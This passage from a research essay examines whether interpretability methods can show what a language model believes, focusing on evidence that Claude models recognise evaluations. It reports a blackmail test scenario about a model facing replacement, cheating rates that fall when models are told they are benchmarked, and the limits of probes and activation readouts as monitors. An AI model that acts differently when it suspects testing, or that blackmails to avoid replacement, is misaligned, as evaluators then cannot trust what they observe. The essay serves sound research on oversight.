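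Their most practical suggestion is to repeat the rabbit experiment for each important claim. If rewriting a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score never supported that claim. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts. A successful test shows that the state affects the model's behaviour in the predicted direction, but other accounts of that state might predict the same behaviour.

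## Claims about what a model believes

Many of the boldest claims based on interpretability results are about beliefs, such as "Claude believed that it was being tested". A belief is a state that has a proposition as its content. Researchers can also state any record as a proposition, for example that the fourth entry of an activation is 2.4, and on the inferential view this is what lets the record serve as evidence. But a nurse can write "the thermometer reads 38 °C" without supposing that the thermometer believes anything. Similarly, a natural language autoencoder might produce the description "this is a safety evaluation" from an activation, and that description expresses a proposition whether or not the model is in a state with that content.

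### Propositional attitudes and thought logging

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability should aim at states of this second kind, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. They include belief, desire, intention, supposition and credence (degree of belief). Knowing which concepts are active in a system doesn't tell us which proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we still need to know the system's attitude to it, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

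Chalmers's central challenge is "thought logging", building a second system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A log could instead list only the most significant attitudes, or only those active at the time. Chalmers expects a neural network's active judgments to be in its activations and its standing beliefs to be in its weights, so an activation trace bears most directly on active judgments.

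He compares the task to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974: given every physical fact about a man called Karl, work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network. They still need a theory of which facts give a state its content. No complete theory exists, but Chalmers finds two principles in most of the candidates:

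- **Information:** a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions.
- **Use:** a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

Probes test what information an internal state carries, and interventions test how the model uses that state. Information is a good guide to what a state represents in perception, but a weaker one for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use is often compatible with several possible contents. Chalmers also mentions the philosopher Harding's requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a state counts as "recognising a test" whenever it is active, it can never be mistaken in the way a belief can.

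### Gaps in four existing methods

Causal tracing, which maps where patching restores an answer, identifies what a model represents almost entirely by how the model uses its internal states. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there, which suggests that the edit changed more than a word. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the proposition. The method also handles only one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and has not been extended to goals or probabilities.

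Probing relies mainly on information. Chalmers's best example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its activations whether a given square held a black tile, and when researchers altered the activations to indicate a white one, the network's moves changed accordingly. Here the two principles agree. But training a probe requires knowing when the proposition is true, which is easy for a board game and hard for most of the world. Standard probes also need separate training for every proposition. Later work partly avoids this by finding names and countries separately and then testing which are bound together, as in "Greg lives in Italy".

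Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but most of what they find resembles concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show what the model believes about the bridge, or whether it has any desires about it. Some features may not be concepts either. For example, one is active when a model flatters its user, which a model can do without having a concept of flattery.

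A chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. Chalmers objects that it is often unfaithful to the process that produced the answer and probably leaves out important attitudes. It is also unavailable for models that do not reason this way.

Natural language autoencoders, which appeared a year after Chalmers's paper, produce unprompted sentences about any activation. This seems to supply what the first three methods lack, but the sentences don't establish the model's attitude toward their content. A description that mentions a test could reflect something the model takes to be true, a topic in the text or an addition by the verbalizer.

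### Could a model have beliefs at all?

Some philosophers hold that beliefs require consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that language models lack these. Chalmers replies by defining "generalized" attitudes that require none of them. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has a mind, and states of this kind may be enough to explain and predict what a system does. This definition lets research on model beliefs proceed without settling the dispute, but evidence of a generalized belief does not show that the model believes anything in the sense most readers will assume.

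According to the most popular theories, the content of a thought also depends on the thinker's environment. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there who is otherwise just like someone on Earth has thoughts about that liquid, not about water. On these theories, activations alone would not determine what a model's states are about. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the interpreter's evidence, or restricting claims to "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. For most purposes, it is enough to describe the content as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

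The claim that a model believes it is being tested shows why the environment matters. If a tester and an ordinary user send a model exactly the same text, its activations will be the same. But the belief "this conversation is a test" would be about a different conversation in each case, and would be true only in the tester's.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a further difficulty, using an argument from W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If attitudes are whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour and organisation, incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well, so there may be no unique log to recover. Suppose a model declines to blackmail someone. It might believe that the situation is a test and want to pass, or believe that it is real and want to avoid harm. Chalmers can appeal to internal evidence as well as behaviour, which should exclude some alternatives,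 but he accepts that use-based theories leave content indeterminate.

One response is to use a less demanding definition of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do. The paper adds that attributing beliefs is harder for language models than for animals, because models' apparent beliefs change easily with context and models readily treat a description as a role to play. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find robust internal representations but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief involves. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports some success in predicting models' decisions from attributed beliefs, but grants that a sceptic could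 accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Does Claude recognise a test?

Developers test models in invented situations and want to know whether they would behave the same way in real ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced, and that Kyle is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder described one of the model's activations as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

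Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such descriptions into a measure. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description at each, and had a language model check whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. If at least one did, they marked the whole transcript as "aware". Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

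These rates don't measure how strongly or how often the model believed anything. If mentions were independent of one another, a rate of 26% would require only about 0.6% of the descriptions to refer to an evaluation. The researchers call the one-in-fifty threshold arbitrary and say the measure is not calibrated. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

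The researchers also state that the model's true belief is "unobservable", so they could not check the measure against it. Instead, they tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed something that should make the belief more or less likely.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on Anthropic's internal coding sessions |
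| Adding a direction associated with being tested, or subtracting it | Higher, or lower | As expected on all six evaluations tried both ways |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

This is a sensible substitute, and failing it would be strong evidence against a measure. But passing it does not show that the measure tracks belief specifically. One realistic rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rewrite made the prompt less likely to be a test, but it also removed the lettered options and the exam style, so a measure of how much a prompt resembles a benchmark would fall too.

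Some of the descriptions that counted as aware suggest that the model recognised a type of task without concluding that it was being evaluated. One was "Consistent with swebench task format", and another referred to a "GPQA-style question", GPQA being a set of science questions. A tutor can likewise recognise an old exam question without concluding that someone is examining the tutor. The two coding sessions behind the 4% were conversations about designing evaluations, so the concept of an evaluation was relevant to them even though the proposition "I am being evaluated" was not.

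*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found the same problem with probes on a small Llama model. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations when the requests were rewritten in benchmark format. Training on all four combinations of format and setting cut this rate to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the new probe had learned the underlying concept, but the informal "evaluation" examples in its training data were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, so it might have learned to recognise that dataset. The new probe also classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations.

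### A model trained to mark evaluations

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to provide a way to check claims about whether a model believes it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol when the system prompt identified the model as a member of that family.

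| Prompts | Nothing more said | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are good evidence that the symbol depends on more than format, because the questions stayed the same and only the statement about the setting changed. Without that statement, the model relied on whether prompts looked like test questions. It did not respond to signs that someone was testing its intentions, though the original Qwen model often mentioned such signs on safety benchmarks.

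The researchers then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the symbol from earlier activations. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median of 0.661 and the best activation oracle 0.632. The Jacobian lens, which approximates the later layers to convert an activation into scores for words, did best, at 0.717. Even these figures overstate the methods' performance, since each comes from the best of several versions. On one set of prompts, knowing whether the text began with "Answer" or "Make" was enough to score 0.973.

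Steering a model along a direction in activation space can have the expected effect even if that direction doesn't indicate, in an ordinary run, whether the model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues computed one such direction from prompts that described the setting as evaluation or deployment. Adding it raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%. But when used as a detector just before the model began to reason, the same direction had a median score of 0.485.

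The answer key is incomplete, because the model learned to produce the symbol and might recognise a test without producing it. On a benchmark about models acting as insider threats, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. A low score could therefore mean either that a method failed to detect recognition or that the model recognised the test without producing the symbol. The study did not test natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's measure, but it gives a reason not to trust a verdict on a single transcript.

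### Weaker claims about the same results

Šekrst and Geld accept that Anthropic's three tests show that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That claim, like several others, can be stated without mentioning belief.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At least one of 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation on 26% of SWE-bench problems | Summarises the record, if the grader is accurate |
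| Its activations differ between these evaluations and ordinary use in a way that the descriptions reflect | The comparison with real traffic |
| It registers that some inputs resemble known benchmarks | Descriptions that name the benchmark, and the realistic rewrites |
| It can often identify an evaluation when asked | Separate tests that ask it |
| It takes itself to be under evaluation and acts accordingly | Would need evidence that the same state changes its choices |

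The fourth claim is that a model can distinguish evaluation from deployment, which is how *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness. The benchmark measures this ability by prompting. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question may itself prompt the inference, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had recognised the test earlier.

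For the last claim, it matters which proposition the model supposedly believes. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI. An agent's success on safety tests did not change significantly when it was told that it was being evaluated, but it rose substantially when the agent was correctly told what the test measured and fell substantially when the stated aim was wrong. Even if a model does believe "this is a test", that belief may therefore predict very little about its behavior.

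Newer models may differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's. The experiment shows that Fable 5.2 uses such information when given it, but not that it reaches the same conclusion unaided.

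Anthropic's more recent measure includes the stronger claim in its definition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a transcript counts only if the model privately believes it is being tested and this affects a significant decision. A judge decides this from readouts of the model's activations, and 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts qualified. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Researchers could estimate this by suppressing the awareness in those transcripts and checking whether the model's choices change, using prompts that separate the format of a test from the fact of being tested.
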